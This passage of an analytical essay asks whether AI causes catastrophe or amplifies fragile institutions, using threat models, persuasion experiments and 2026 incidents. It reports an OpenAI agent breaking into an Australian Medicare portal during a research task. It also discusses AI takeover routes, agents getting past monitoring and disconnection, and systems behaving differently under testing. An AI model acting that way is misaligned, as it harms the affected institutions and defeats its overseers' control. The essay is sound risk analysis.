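Kasirzadeh analyses the decisive route as a pattern of connections in which one system starts all the disruption. It can reach almost every part of the world economy through the networks that link finance, factories and power stations. Nothing limits its growth in the way that running short of prey limits a growing population of predators, because gaining computing power makes it easier for the system to gain more. This route doesn't depend on weak institutions, so the argument for it doesn't need to claim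 that AI exploits or creates weakness.

On the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions over a long period. Each disruption mostly affects one part of society, such as the labour market or the news, but the effects spread and compound. Society becomes worse at correcting itself, until an event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where no single emission does much harm.

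Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040 called the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this scenario, faked evidence has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Citizens who expect constant surveillance censor themselves.

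Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, and riots follow. People who have stopped trusting official information don't cooperate with efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

The accumulative hypothesis requires AI to weaken the world, which need not be weak at the start, although existing weakness would shorten the process. The scenario would support the hypothesis better if its trigger were smaller. Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could set off the collapse once systems are fragile enough, but losing power on three continents at once is a large disturbance that might wreck even a healthy world. To find out how much the preceding fifteen years mattered, we would have to ask what the same attack would have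 done in 2025. A regional power cut that grids normally recover from in a day would illustrate the hypothesis more clearly.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered, partly with the help of vaccines and goods that came through the same connections. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis, about catastrophes that are not existential, which is easier to believe.

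### When damage outruns repair

The accumulative hypothesis depends heavily on the idea that societies lose their ability to correct themselves. This kind of feedback loop, in which a threat reduces the capacity to respond to it, is sometimes called a disempowerment spiral.

Suppose that fraud, outages and court cases involving AI give a government 10 units of repair work each year, and that it can do 12. But every 10 units of work left undone reduce its yearly capacity by 1, because staff resign and citizens stop cooperating. If a crisis leaves a backlog of 10 units, capacity falls to 11, which is still enough to clear the backlog within about eight years. If a worse crisis leaves 30 units, capacity falls to 9, which is less than the 10 units of new work that arrive each year. The backlog then grows, slowly at first and then faster, and within 25 years the government can no longer do any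 repair work.

The tipping point in this example is a backlog of 20 units. If AI adds 11 units of work a year instead of 10, the tipping point falls to 10 units. A crisis that leaves 15 units undone now starts the spiral, whereas the country would once have recovered from it. The crisis might be a flood or a bank failure unrelated to AI.

In this model, a country can look stable for years and still be close to the tipping point, so a long record without disaster is not very reassuring. But the backlog is visible long before disaster. Real governments, unlike the one in the model, can borrow, hire and get help from abroad, and a crisis sometimes improves their performance.

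### Bales on polycrisis

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives a more concrete account of how AI might wear down a society's capacity to respond. A polycrisis is a set of harms that make one another worse. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, rules out the usual takeover story by assuming that power stays spread among many people and organizations, that change is slow enough for people to keep up with the help of AI tools, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions. The argument then has three steps.

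The first step is that AI will cause several kinds of harm. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, easier access to weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. As an example of a costly cyberattack, Bales cites WannaCry, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Language models' hacking skills were still rudimentary when Bales finished the paper in February 2025. They no longer are, which makes this step more convincing now.

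Bales next argues that the harms will interact, doing much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. To support this, Bales concentrates on four ways one harm can weaken a society's response to all the others, rather than going through the harms pair by pair.

- Unemployment and inequality can break the social contract. Bales draws on Turchin and on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that inequality drives more people to seek elite positions. Those who fail turn against the elite, with support from others whom inequality has alienated.
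- Responding to repeated AI harms can use up a society's capacity. In Britain, COVID-19 took so much of the health system's staff and equipment at its peak that little was left for anything else.
- Rich people can buy protection, for example in private hospitals and gated communities, so the people with the most power to act have less reason to.
- Disinformation can leave people unable to agree on what the problem is.

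The first of these closely resembles Goldstone's account of England before the Civil War, when too many gentlemen competed for too few posts. In Bales's version, the pressure comes from AI instead of population growth.

Bales's interaction is between one AI harm and another, while k measures the interaction between AI and fragility. The two are closely related, because AI can create the fragility that a later AI harm exploits. For example, automation could leave a government short of tax revenue and public support, and so more vulnerable to an AI-assisted cyberattack. The polycrisis account therefore needs both claims, but it doesn't require society to be weak before AI arrives. Existing institutions still matter, because a country with generous unemployment insurance would probably keep its social contract for longer.

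The last step leads from interacting harms to an existential catastrophe, which Bales takes to include a permanent dictatorship as well as extinction. A few people, companies or countries might gain power that nobody could take back. Control might instead pass to many AI systems that compete on behalf of narrow groups, or that pursue measurable targets such as economic output at the expense of well-being. Or AI systems might seize power from a society too disorganized to stop them. A polycrisis would lower a country's Elo rating, as used above for conflicts between countries and AI systems, so a less capable AI system could win.

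Strong institutions do not always protect against takeover, because a government that controls everything gives an attacker a single target. Bales mentions the suggestion that the Spanish found it easier to conquer large parts of South America, where power was concentrated, than North America, where it was dispersed.

Bales aims only to show that polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, and succeeds. The paper doesn't show that the interactions between harms would decide the outcome. As Bales points out, the last step of the argument doesn't require that the catastrophe would have been avoided without those interactions. Someone could therefore accept all three steps and still think that an engineered pathogen would have caused the catastrophe by itself. Some of the routes to catastrophe also assume exhausted governments, while others assume nearly all-powerful ones. Bales replies that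 AI might weaken some states and strengthen others, or weaken a state first and so help an autocrat take it over. That could happen, but it means that evidence of states becoming either weaker or stronger could count as support for the argument.

### Institutions that work but stop serving people

People could also lose control of institutions that are still running smoothly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to give people what they want, and people will have less power to insist. This could happen without any AI system rebelling. Each company or government that hands work to AI may be making a sensible choice, because it would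 otherwise fall behind its rivals.

Some governments that live on oil revenue need little from their citizens and listen to them less, yet they can be very stable. A state that runs on AI might likewise survive shocks better than a democracy does, so fragility explains only part of gradual disempowerment. AI itself causes people's loss of bargaining power. Strong courts and elections might slow the process, but it is hard to say for how long, because they also depend on people whom those in power need.

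*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a related condition called a state of vulnerability, which society reaches when AI systems have, or could easily get, the access and resources to cause a loss of control if they malfunctioned or had a misaligned goal. The malfunction would be a trigger, while the structuring cause would be all the earlier decisions to give AI systems access, most of them harmless when they were made.

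The accounts need different things to be true:

| Account | Must society be weak before AI? | Must AI create weakness? |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive hypothesis | No | No |
| Risk factors | On some routes | On some routes |
| Accumulative hypothesis | No, though it speeds things up | Yes |
| Polycrisis | No | Yes, and other AI harms then exploit it |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Yes, as lost bargaining power |
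| State of vulnerability | No | Yes, as access given to AI systems |

None of these accounts always requires weakness that existed before AI, as the common picture of AI as an amplifier does.

### Persuasion as a test case

Political chatbots are the closest parallel to Luther's pamphlets, and researchers can run experiments on them that nobody could run on print. If AI damages societies by corrupting public debate, it should at least be able to change people's minds.

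AI can persuade people in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader shifted their ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

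| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, averaged over two experiments | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

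AI won mainly by producing more text. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. The printing press also gave its users an advantage by producing more text. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were barely more likely to feel that a partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

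The experiments also give a little evidence on who is vulnerable. AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups compared, and was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). This pattern fits an independent cause better than an amplifier. But all the participants were volunteers, and the experiments compared individuals rather than healthy and unhealthy democracies.

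When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, usually ten months later, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. A lasting shift of 1.9 points could matter to an accumulative account if the effects of repeated conversations added up, but these experiments did not test that.

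### Getting people to listen

People in ordinary life can ignore a persuader. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One randomly chosen group had a chatbot that secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third had an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

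Eight weeks of secret argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Since a chatbot can't force people into that conversation, Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

To be persuaded, people must both receive a message and accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller. Survey experiments mostly measure acceptance because researchers ensure that people receive the message. The same is true of the experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which involved 19,145 people and found that leading models were more persuasive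 than standard campaign advertisements.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds very few effects outside experiments. In the 2026 American midterms, one campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7% of those voters replied. Even if everyone who replied had changed their opinion by the full 21 points, the average shift among all voters texted would have been less than half a point. Earlier covert campaigns from Russia, China and Iran used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubt that success in experiments carries over to the real world.

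Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and then did worse than the polls predicted. But they might have done worse still without them, and evidence about advertisements may not apply to conversations. The low reply rate is better evidence because it shows where the process fails.

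A shift of 1 point can do harm. If 40% of voters used a chatbot that moved their support for a candidate from 50% to 51%, the candidate would win by 0.8 points instead of tying, and close elections are decided by smaller margins. The company that ran the chatbot, or anybody who had tampered with it, would have that influence without needing anyone to answer a text message. The experiment tested one policy over eight weeks, so a longer campaign on a topic that people often raise might have a larger effect.

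Warnings and education can reduce AI's influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested warnings on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 issues, while a simple label made little difference. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that brief education about AI also helps people resist it. A country that taught its citizens about AI systems and required those systems to disclose their purpose would probably be harder to influence, so AI persuasion partly amplifies existing fragility.

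Luther's pamphlets reached people more easily because readers paid for them and passed on what they read. A conversation with a chatbot is usually private and written for one person, who has less reason to pass it on. The comparison with print therefore works for how arguments are produced, but much less well for how they spread.

More importantly, none of these experiments measured fragility. Someone who changes their mind about an economic policy has not made their country weaker, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI persuasion could leave people better informed if its claims are true. In the bank story, the damage occurred because people no longer believed the central bank. To test whether AI creates this kind of distrust, researchers would have to measure whether months of exposure to AI-generated falsehoods make people less willing to believe accurate warnings from a reliable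 source.

### What would count against the accumulative accounts

The accumulative hypothesis, in which small harms build up unseen until something triggers a collapse, can seem too loose to be proved wrong. Its supporters could read any decline as accumulating harm and any period of stability as the time before the tipping point. Kasirzadeh answers a similar objection, that the hypothesis is too complex to be useful, by saying that the world is complex and that researchers should monitor it for warning signs. That is reasonable advice, but researchers also need to specify which observations would count against the hypothesis.

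In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) write about risks that build up through everyday use, such as an assistant that keeps confirming a user's suspicion of other people. They require anyone who alleges such a harm to name an adverse outcome and compare suitable cases over time. If a user grows lonelier while using an assistant, the assistant may be the cause, or lonely people may turn to assistants, or both. They are right that the difficulty of measuring these harms is not evidence that the harms are absent, but it isn't evidence that they are present either.

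The most direct evidence against the accounts in this section would come from recovery times. If AI is making societies more fragile, shocks of the same size should do more damage over time or take longer to repair. A researcher could record how long banks, hospitals and courts take to return to normal after comparable failures. If those times stayed the same or fell for ten years while AI use grew rapidly, m would be close to zero or negative for those institutions. Finding no growing backlog would be strong evidence against a spiral, much stronger than finding no collapse.

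Places that adopt AI early should also become more fragile than similar places that adopt it late. This comparison has the same problem as the one between cities with and without presses. An understaffed court may adopt AI because it is already failing, which would make AI look harmful. Researchers would need an instrumental variable, perhaps the order in which a government happened to install a new system.

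If the harms interact as Bales describes, regions that suffer both heavy job losses and heavy disinformation should do worse than the sum of the two effects measured separately. If the effects only add up in case after case, AI could still do a great deal of harm, but the result would be a set of separate problems rather than a polycrisis. To test the gradual disempowerment argument, researchers could check whether governments that replace many of their employees with AI still change their policies when voters want them to. If these governments remain as responsive as before, dependence on human workers was not what kept them responsive.

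People who defend these accounts could make them much easier to test by naming the institutions they expect to weaken, the measure they would use and a date. The eight-week experiment already comes close to such a test for one route, covert shifts in political opinion caused by everyday chatbots, and it found a much smaller effect than the open conversations had suggested. Its result doesn't apply to the routes through unemployment, the loss of skilled staff or the access companies give AI agents, which nobody has yet tested as directly.

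## How a threat model can separate the two

Most AI threat models describe a single case, in which AI systems attack or malfunction and society can't cope. This is the fragile country with AI, one of the four cases in the table of invented risks. By itself, it can't show whether AI is an independent cause or an amplifier. Historians of print had the same problem while they argued only about the Reformation.

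A threat model is more useful if its author also works through the missing cases:

1. Fix the outcome exactly, including its size and date.
2. Keep the same AI, but suppose the institutions are sound.
3. Keep the same fragility, but take away the AI.
4. Ask whether AI produced the fragility.
5. Look for places or periods where one factor varies and the other does not.
6. State the result as a range.

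### The steps in the bank story

The choice of outcome can change the answer. Rubin's estimate of print's effect fell from 52 points to 29 when the date moved from 1530 to 1600. In the bank story, a week without card payments, a run on the banks and a civil war are three different outcomes. AI might be almost an independent cause of the week without card payments, because the agents are so good at breaking into computers. It might be an amplifier of the civil war, because only a divided country goes to war over a banking failure.

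"Sound institutions" also needs a definition. In the bank story, it could mean backups that staff have tested, a central bank that most savers believe, and an army that obeys one government, as long as some real country meets this standard.

Imagining the attack without AI requires deciding whether the gang would have hired human hackers instead. It also requires deciding whether the banks would still have AI, since they use it to find their own flaws. A regulator who can keep AI agents only from criminals should imagine a world in which the banks still have theirs.

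If AI produced some of the fragility, the author also needs to know what the country was like before AI arrived.

The best comparisons come from chance events, such as the deaths of printers in German cities. A similar comparison might be possible for AI if a supplier's bankruptcy delayed a new system in half of a country's hospitals. Researchers should also check whether an irrelevant factor explains the outcome equally well, as Zhao did with placebo tests.

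The last step is to calculate how much of the risk added by AI depends on fragility. Suppose analysts accept the invented risks without AI of 1% in a sound country and 3% in a fragile one. With AI, they can only narrow the risk to between 1.5% and 4% in the sound country and between 8% and 14% in the fragile one. AI then adds 0.5 to 3 percentage points in the sound country and 5 to 11 in the fragile one. At one extreme, 3 of the 5 points added in the fragile country would be added even without fragility, so fragility accounts for 40% of what AI adds. At the other, only 0.5 of the 11 points would be, so fragility accounts for 95%. The range is wide, but AI is partly an amplifier throughout it.

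If the risk in the sound country could be as high as 8%, AI might add 7 points there and only 5 in the fragile country. The analysts should then say that they cannot tell which country AI would harm more.

### Drought and the war in Syria

The phrase "threat multiplier" became popular after 2007, when a panel of retired American generals and admirals applied it to climate change. Calling something a threat multiplier is the same kind of claim as calling it an amplifier. Researchers have tested in detail one such claim about the civil war that began in Syria in 2011.

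In *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent and implications of the recent Syrian drought* (2015), the climate scientist Colin Kelley and colleagues proposed a chain of causes linking global warming to unrest in Syria. They estimated that warming had made a drought as severe as the one in 2007–2010 two to three times more likely. Harvests failed, and as many as 1.5 million people moved to the edges of cities that were already overcrowded and badly governed, where unrest grew. Kelley and colleagues also blamed government farming policies that used up groundwater, so they did not treat drought as an independent cause.

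Jan Selby and colleagues examined each link in the chain in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited* (2017). They found no clear and reliable evidence that global warming had contributed to the drought. They concluded that far fewer than 1.5 million people had moved because of the drought, and that economic reforms, including cuts to fuel subsidies, had also driven farmers off the land. They also found no solid evidence that the migrants had helped to start the war.

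Kelley and colleagues replied that they had called climate a contributing factor, not the sole cause. That is fair, but it makes the size of the contribution more important. If each of three links in a causal chain is half as strong as a theory supposes, and the effects are proportional, the total effect is an eighth as large. The chain can then be too weak to explain the outcome even if every link is partly true.

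It also helps to compare Syria with parts of Iraq and Turkey, which suffered the same drought under different governments, and with Tunisia, Egypt and Libya, which had uprisings within months of Syria's but not its drought. Libya's uprising turned into a civil war. So an Arab dictatorship could break down in 2011 without a drought, although Syria's might have lasted longer if the harvests had been good.

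Selby and colleagues' findings leave open the possibility that drought sometimes amplifies political fragility. A better test would be whether protests started earlier, or were larger, in Syrian towns that took in many displaced farmers than in similar towns that took in few. Someone who claims that AI will multiply an existing threat should likewise say how large an effect each causal link has and where that effect should appear first.

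### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security analysts already split risk into parts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security from a think tank in Washington, uses a common formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors who might do harm, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability is the weakness that lets them succeed, and consequence is the resulting damage. The formula helps identify where to intervene. Polio vaccination, for example, greatly reduced the risk without eliminating the virus, mainly by making people less vulnerable.

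Because the terms multiply, the effect of changing one depends on the others. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack each year, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. Attacks succeed 10% of the time in a sound country and 60% of the time in a fragile one. AI might double the chance of an attack to 20%. It might also make attacks harder to stop, so that they succeed 50% of the time in the sound country and 70% in the fragile one.

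| Expected deaths per year | Sound country | Fragile country |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 60 |
| AI doubles the chance of an attack | 20 | 120 |
| AI also makes attacks harder to stop | 100 | 140 |

If AI only makes attacks more common, it adds 10 deaths in the sound country and 60 in the fragile one, which makes it an amplifier. If it also makes attacks harder to stop, it adds 90 deaths in the sound country and 80 in the fragile one, which makes it roughly an independent cause. The formula allows either result, so an analyst who lets AI change only the threat has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that AI is an amplifier.

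The Federation of American Scientists warns that the formula is a rule of thumb and that its terms are not independent. Attackers adapt to defences, and AI may change all three terms at once. Weak oversight of a powerful AI system is a vulnerability, but it could also let the system become a threat itself. In that case, we can't model better institutions and assume the threat stays the same.

*Converging Risks* also discusses two older theories that differ on how much good institutions can achieve. Normal accident theory holds that accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and whose failures spread faster than operators can diagnose them. High-reliability theory holds that disciplined organizations can run dangerous systems with very few accidents, as they do on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control. If AI systems mostly fit normal accident theory,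 good institutions would offer limited protection and AI would be closer to an independent cause of catastrophe. The evidence for high-reliability theory comes from tightly controlled organizations, but AI systems often operate across many organizations and countries. Good management of any one organization may therefore protect people less than it does on an aircraft carrier.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces six risks from hazard to event to consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen and the consequence is mass casualties. Separating these steps shows where people could intervene, from limiting what the model can do to preparing for a pandemic.

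The choice of hazard largely determines whether AI looks like the cause. In Chin's pathway for war between states, the hazard is an unstable geopolitical environment, and almost any event could set off the conflict. AI contributes before that event, through the race to develop it. An analyst could describe the biological pathway the same way, with a neglected public health system as the hazard and the AI-assisted attack as the event. Chin accepts that the distinction between hazards and other sources of risk is partly subjective.

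Chin's flowcharts do not show how causes interact. Two arrows leading to the same box could mean that either cause is enough, that both are necessary or that their effects add up. Chin gives one scenario for each risk, assigns no probabilities and analyses the risks separately, while acknowledging that real risks may combine.

The historical parallels in Chin's paper also lack comparison cases. As a parallel for a sudden loss of control to AI, Chin cites the 1973 military coup that ended 46 years of democratic rule in Chile. The coup shows that an established government can lose power quickly to a well-organized conspiracy. To learn how much good institutions protect against this, we would also need to study coups that failed and countries where the army never attempted one.

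### Three events of 2026

Each of the following events involved AI, weak institutions or both, though none was a catastrophe. In October, programmers rushed out fixes for flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. In November, a series of outages hit large American organizations. The table shows how far the main questions about each event can be answered from the public record.

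| Question | PHP flaws | Medicare breach | November outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the outcome? | Sites went offline, but no mass hacking by late October | Access to non-public files, with no sign that personal data leaked | Several separate failures |
| Same AI, sound institutions? | Largely answered | One useful comparison | Not answered |
| Same fragility, no AI? | Partly answered | Largely unanswered | Answered for some, if the official accounts are right |
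| Did AI produce the weakness? | Mostly no | No sign of it | Possibly for one outage, indirectly |

### The PHP flaws

The more serious flaw could let a stranger take over a web server without logging in. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of it in 2024, during work that followed an outside audit, but nobody then knew how to exploit it. The security team considered several fixes, but each risked breaking other software or creating new problems. The team made decisions by consensus, had few people who understood that part of PHP, and repeatedly started and abandoned work on a fix. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

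On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem. This time Calif had a working attack. The foundation made a fix its top priority and planned to give large web hosts the patch before announcing it. Details leaked in October, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

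The record fairly clearly indicates that sound institutions would have reduced the risk. If the team had released a good fix in 2025, that flaw would already have been closed on every updated server when the same AI tools were used. More money would probably have helped. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) says that a limited budget restricted the scope of the 2024 audit, and Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security snafu* reports that the project has only one full-time employee. But even a well-funded organization would have faced the technical trade-offs.

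AI probably brought the discovery of the flaw forward, but nobody knows by how long. After the first signs of the flaw appeared, about two years passed without a known working attack. However, people could have found it eventually without AI. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how the researcher Stefan Esser found a similar flaw in PHP's memory limit in 2004, long before today's AI tools.

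AI did not produce the main weakness, which already existed in 2024, but it did add to the team's workload. Between July and mid-October the team handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, and the foundation attributes the growing number of reports to AI-assisted research. AI also helps the team sort those reports, and it helped expose the flaw to people who wanted to fix it. So AI could be making PHP less fragile overall.

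*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did. However, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out. Because of the leak, these attempts do not prove that attackers had found the flaws themselves. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, Whittaker (2026) thinks that some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or discovered the flaws independently.

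Mass hacking did not follow. Whittaker credits the early distribution of patches, and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. The absence of a disaster can't settle that, because we would expect it whether the danger was exaggerated or the response worked.

Servers running outdated software could help settle the question. One analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. If attackers compromise many more of these than of comparable patched servers over the next year, the danger was real and patching reduced it. Researchers would need to allow for the old servers' other weaknesses, since an owner who doesn't update PHP probably neglects other maintenance too.

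### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's research team had asked an internal agent to study public spending on medicine. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes this sequence, drawing on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

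This resembles the two countries in the bank story. The same agent tried the same task at two agencies and got into only one, which suggests that the agencies' defences mattered, as they would if AI were an amplifier. But this is one pair of agencies, and the published timeline does not show why the first attempt failed. The institute may have had better security, or the agent may have stopped too soon.

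We also don't know whether someone would have breached the portal without AI. The flaw let an outsider send commands to the server without a password, so a human hacker could presumably have used it, though a human researcher looking up medical spending almost certainly would not have. AI therefore made a difference to this breach, but its effect on the portal's overall risk depends on how many hackers were looking for such flaws.

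Both organizations were slow to notice. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it the next day. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Better procedures at Services Australia could have saved several days after the email arrived, but the agency had already failed to detect the intrusion for 83 days. A threat model should list OpenAI's failures separately, because they concern how a developer supervised its agent rather than Australia's fragility.

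The outcome was minor. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the portal held non-sensitive information and that investigators had found no evidence of access to personal data. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the breach might also extend to three other government systems. If investigators published what happened at each, we would have more than one pair to compare.

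### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

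"The November outages" is therefore a poor choice of outcome, because it treats several failures as one event. Failures sometimes cluster by chance. If outages of this size happened independently at an average rate of two a week, five or more would fall in the same week two or three times a year. At an average of one a week, that would happen about once every five years. These rates are invented, and judging whether the November cluster needs a special explanation requires the real one.

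One of the outages, at the National Security Agency, may be indirectly connected to AI. The US director of national intelligence attributed it to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Patches and other updates can also cause outages when AI isn't involved. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals.

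To measure AI's contribution, researchers could compare how many urgent patches organizations install now with how many they installed before AI tools became common, and count how often a patch causes an outage. If the number of patches had tripled and the failure rate per patch had stayed the same, outages from patching would have tripled. To see how much of the harm depends on how well an organization is run, researchers could check whether organizations that test patches on a few machines first had fewer outages than those that install them everywhere at once.

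### When there is nothing to compare

A critic could object that this approach works for small events but not for the catastrophes that matter most. No AI system has ever taken over a country, so there are no cases to compare between sound and fragile countries, and there never will be if the first takeover is also the last.

The objection is right about the catastrophe as a whole, but it is weaker for the individual steps. An agent that seized a country's power grid would have to get past passwords, monitoring and people who could disconnect it. Attempts to get past each of these have succeeded and failed many times on a smaller scale. We can therefore study whether good institutions make a difference at each step, although the steps may combine in ways nobody has seen.

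Near misses are useful evidence about the early steps. The Medicare breach shows that an agent can get into a government system and go unnoticed for weeks. Near misses are much weaker evidence of how often such an event would become a catastrophe. If 30 similar near misses have all ended harmlessly, the chance that the next one ends in disaster could still be about 10%, by a standard statistical rule that divides three by the number of cases. The known cases are also a biased sample, since they include only those somebody noticed, and a record from weaker AI systems may be a poor guide to stronger ones.

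Simulations can supply cases that have not occurred. A central bank could build copies of two payment systems, one with tested backups and one without, and let the same AI agents attack both. It could then repeat the exercise with human hackers. This would produce rough versions of all four cases within a few weeks, at least for the loss of payment records. It would not show whether savers would panic or soldiers would disobey orders, because the designers would have to write those reactions into the exercise. An AI system may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested.

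In structured expert judgement, experts give numerical estimates under fixed rules, usually separately at first and with their reasons. In a well-known method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts also answer questions whose answers the organizers already know, and the estimates of those who do well get more weight. This helps identify overconfident experts. But someone who estimates bank failures accurately may have no special insight into an AI takeover, and a group of experts can share the same mistake.

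The organizers should ask for all four risks, because experts can give the same estimate of catastrophe and still disagree about whether AI is a cause or an amplifier. Suppose two experts both put the risk for a fragile country at 3% without AI and 12% with it. For a sound country, both say 1% without AI, but with AI one says 2% and the other says 10%. They would seem to agree if they were asked only about the fragile country. But the first expert thinks AI is mostly an amplifier, and the second thinks it would add 9 points of risk to either country.

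## Where mitigation should focus

Two experts can agree that a fragile country faces a 12% yearly risk of catastrophe but disagree about whether AI amplifies existing fragility or is an independent cause. They can still give the country the same advice about AI, but they would give it different advice about its banks, courts and power grid.

### Two worlds with the same risk

The formula for the four invented risks, R = b + ca + df + kaf, can give a fragile country the same risks in two different worlds. In both, the baseline risk b is 1 and fragility alone adds d = 2. In the amplifier world, AI alone adds c = 1 and its interaction with fragility adds k = 8. In the independent-cause world, c is 9 and k is 0.

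| | Amplifier world | Independent-cause world |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 12% | 12% |
| Risk without the AI hazard | 3% | 3% |
| Risk with sound institutions | 2% | 10% |
| Risk with sound institutions and no AI hazard | 1% | 1% |

Removing the AI hazard saves 9 points in both worlds. Repairing the institutions saves 10 points in the amplifier world but only 2 in the independent-cause world, and those 2 are unrelated to AI. So for a fragile country, the dispute affects the value of institutional repair but not the value of AI safeguards. Such a country would be mistaken to neglect AI safeguards on the grounds that AI is only an amplifier.

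A sound country, by contrast, has nothing left to repair, so for it the dispute is about how much AI safeguards are worth. Removing the AI hazard would save it 1 point in the amplifier world and 9 in the independent-cause world.

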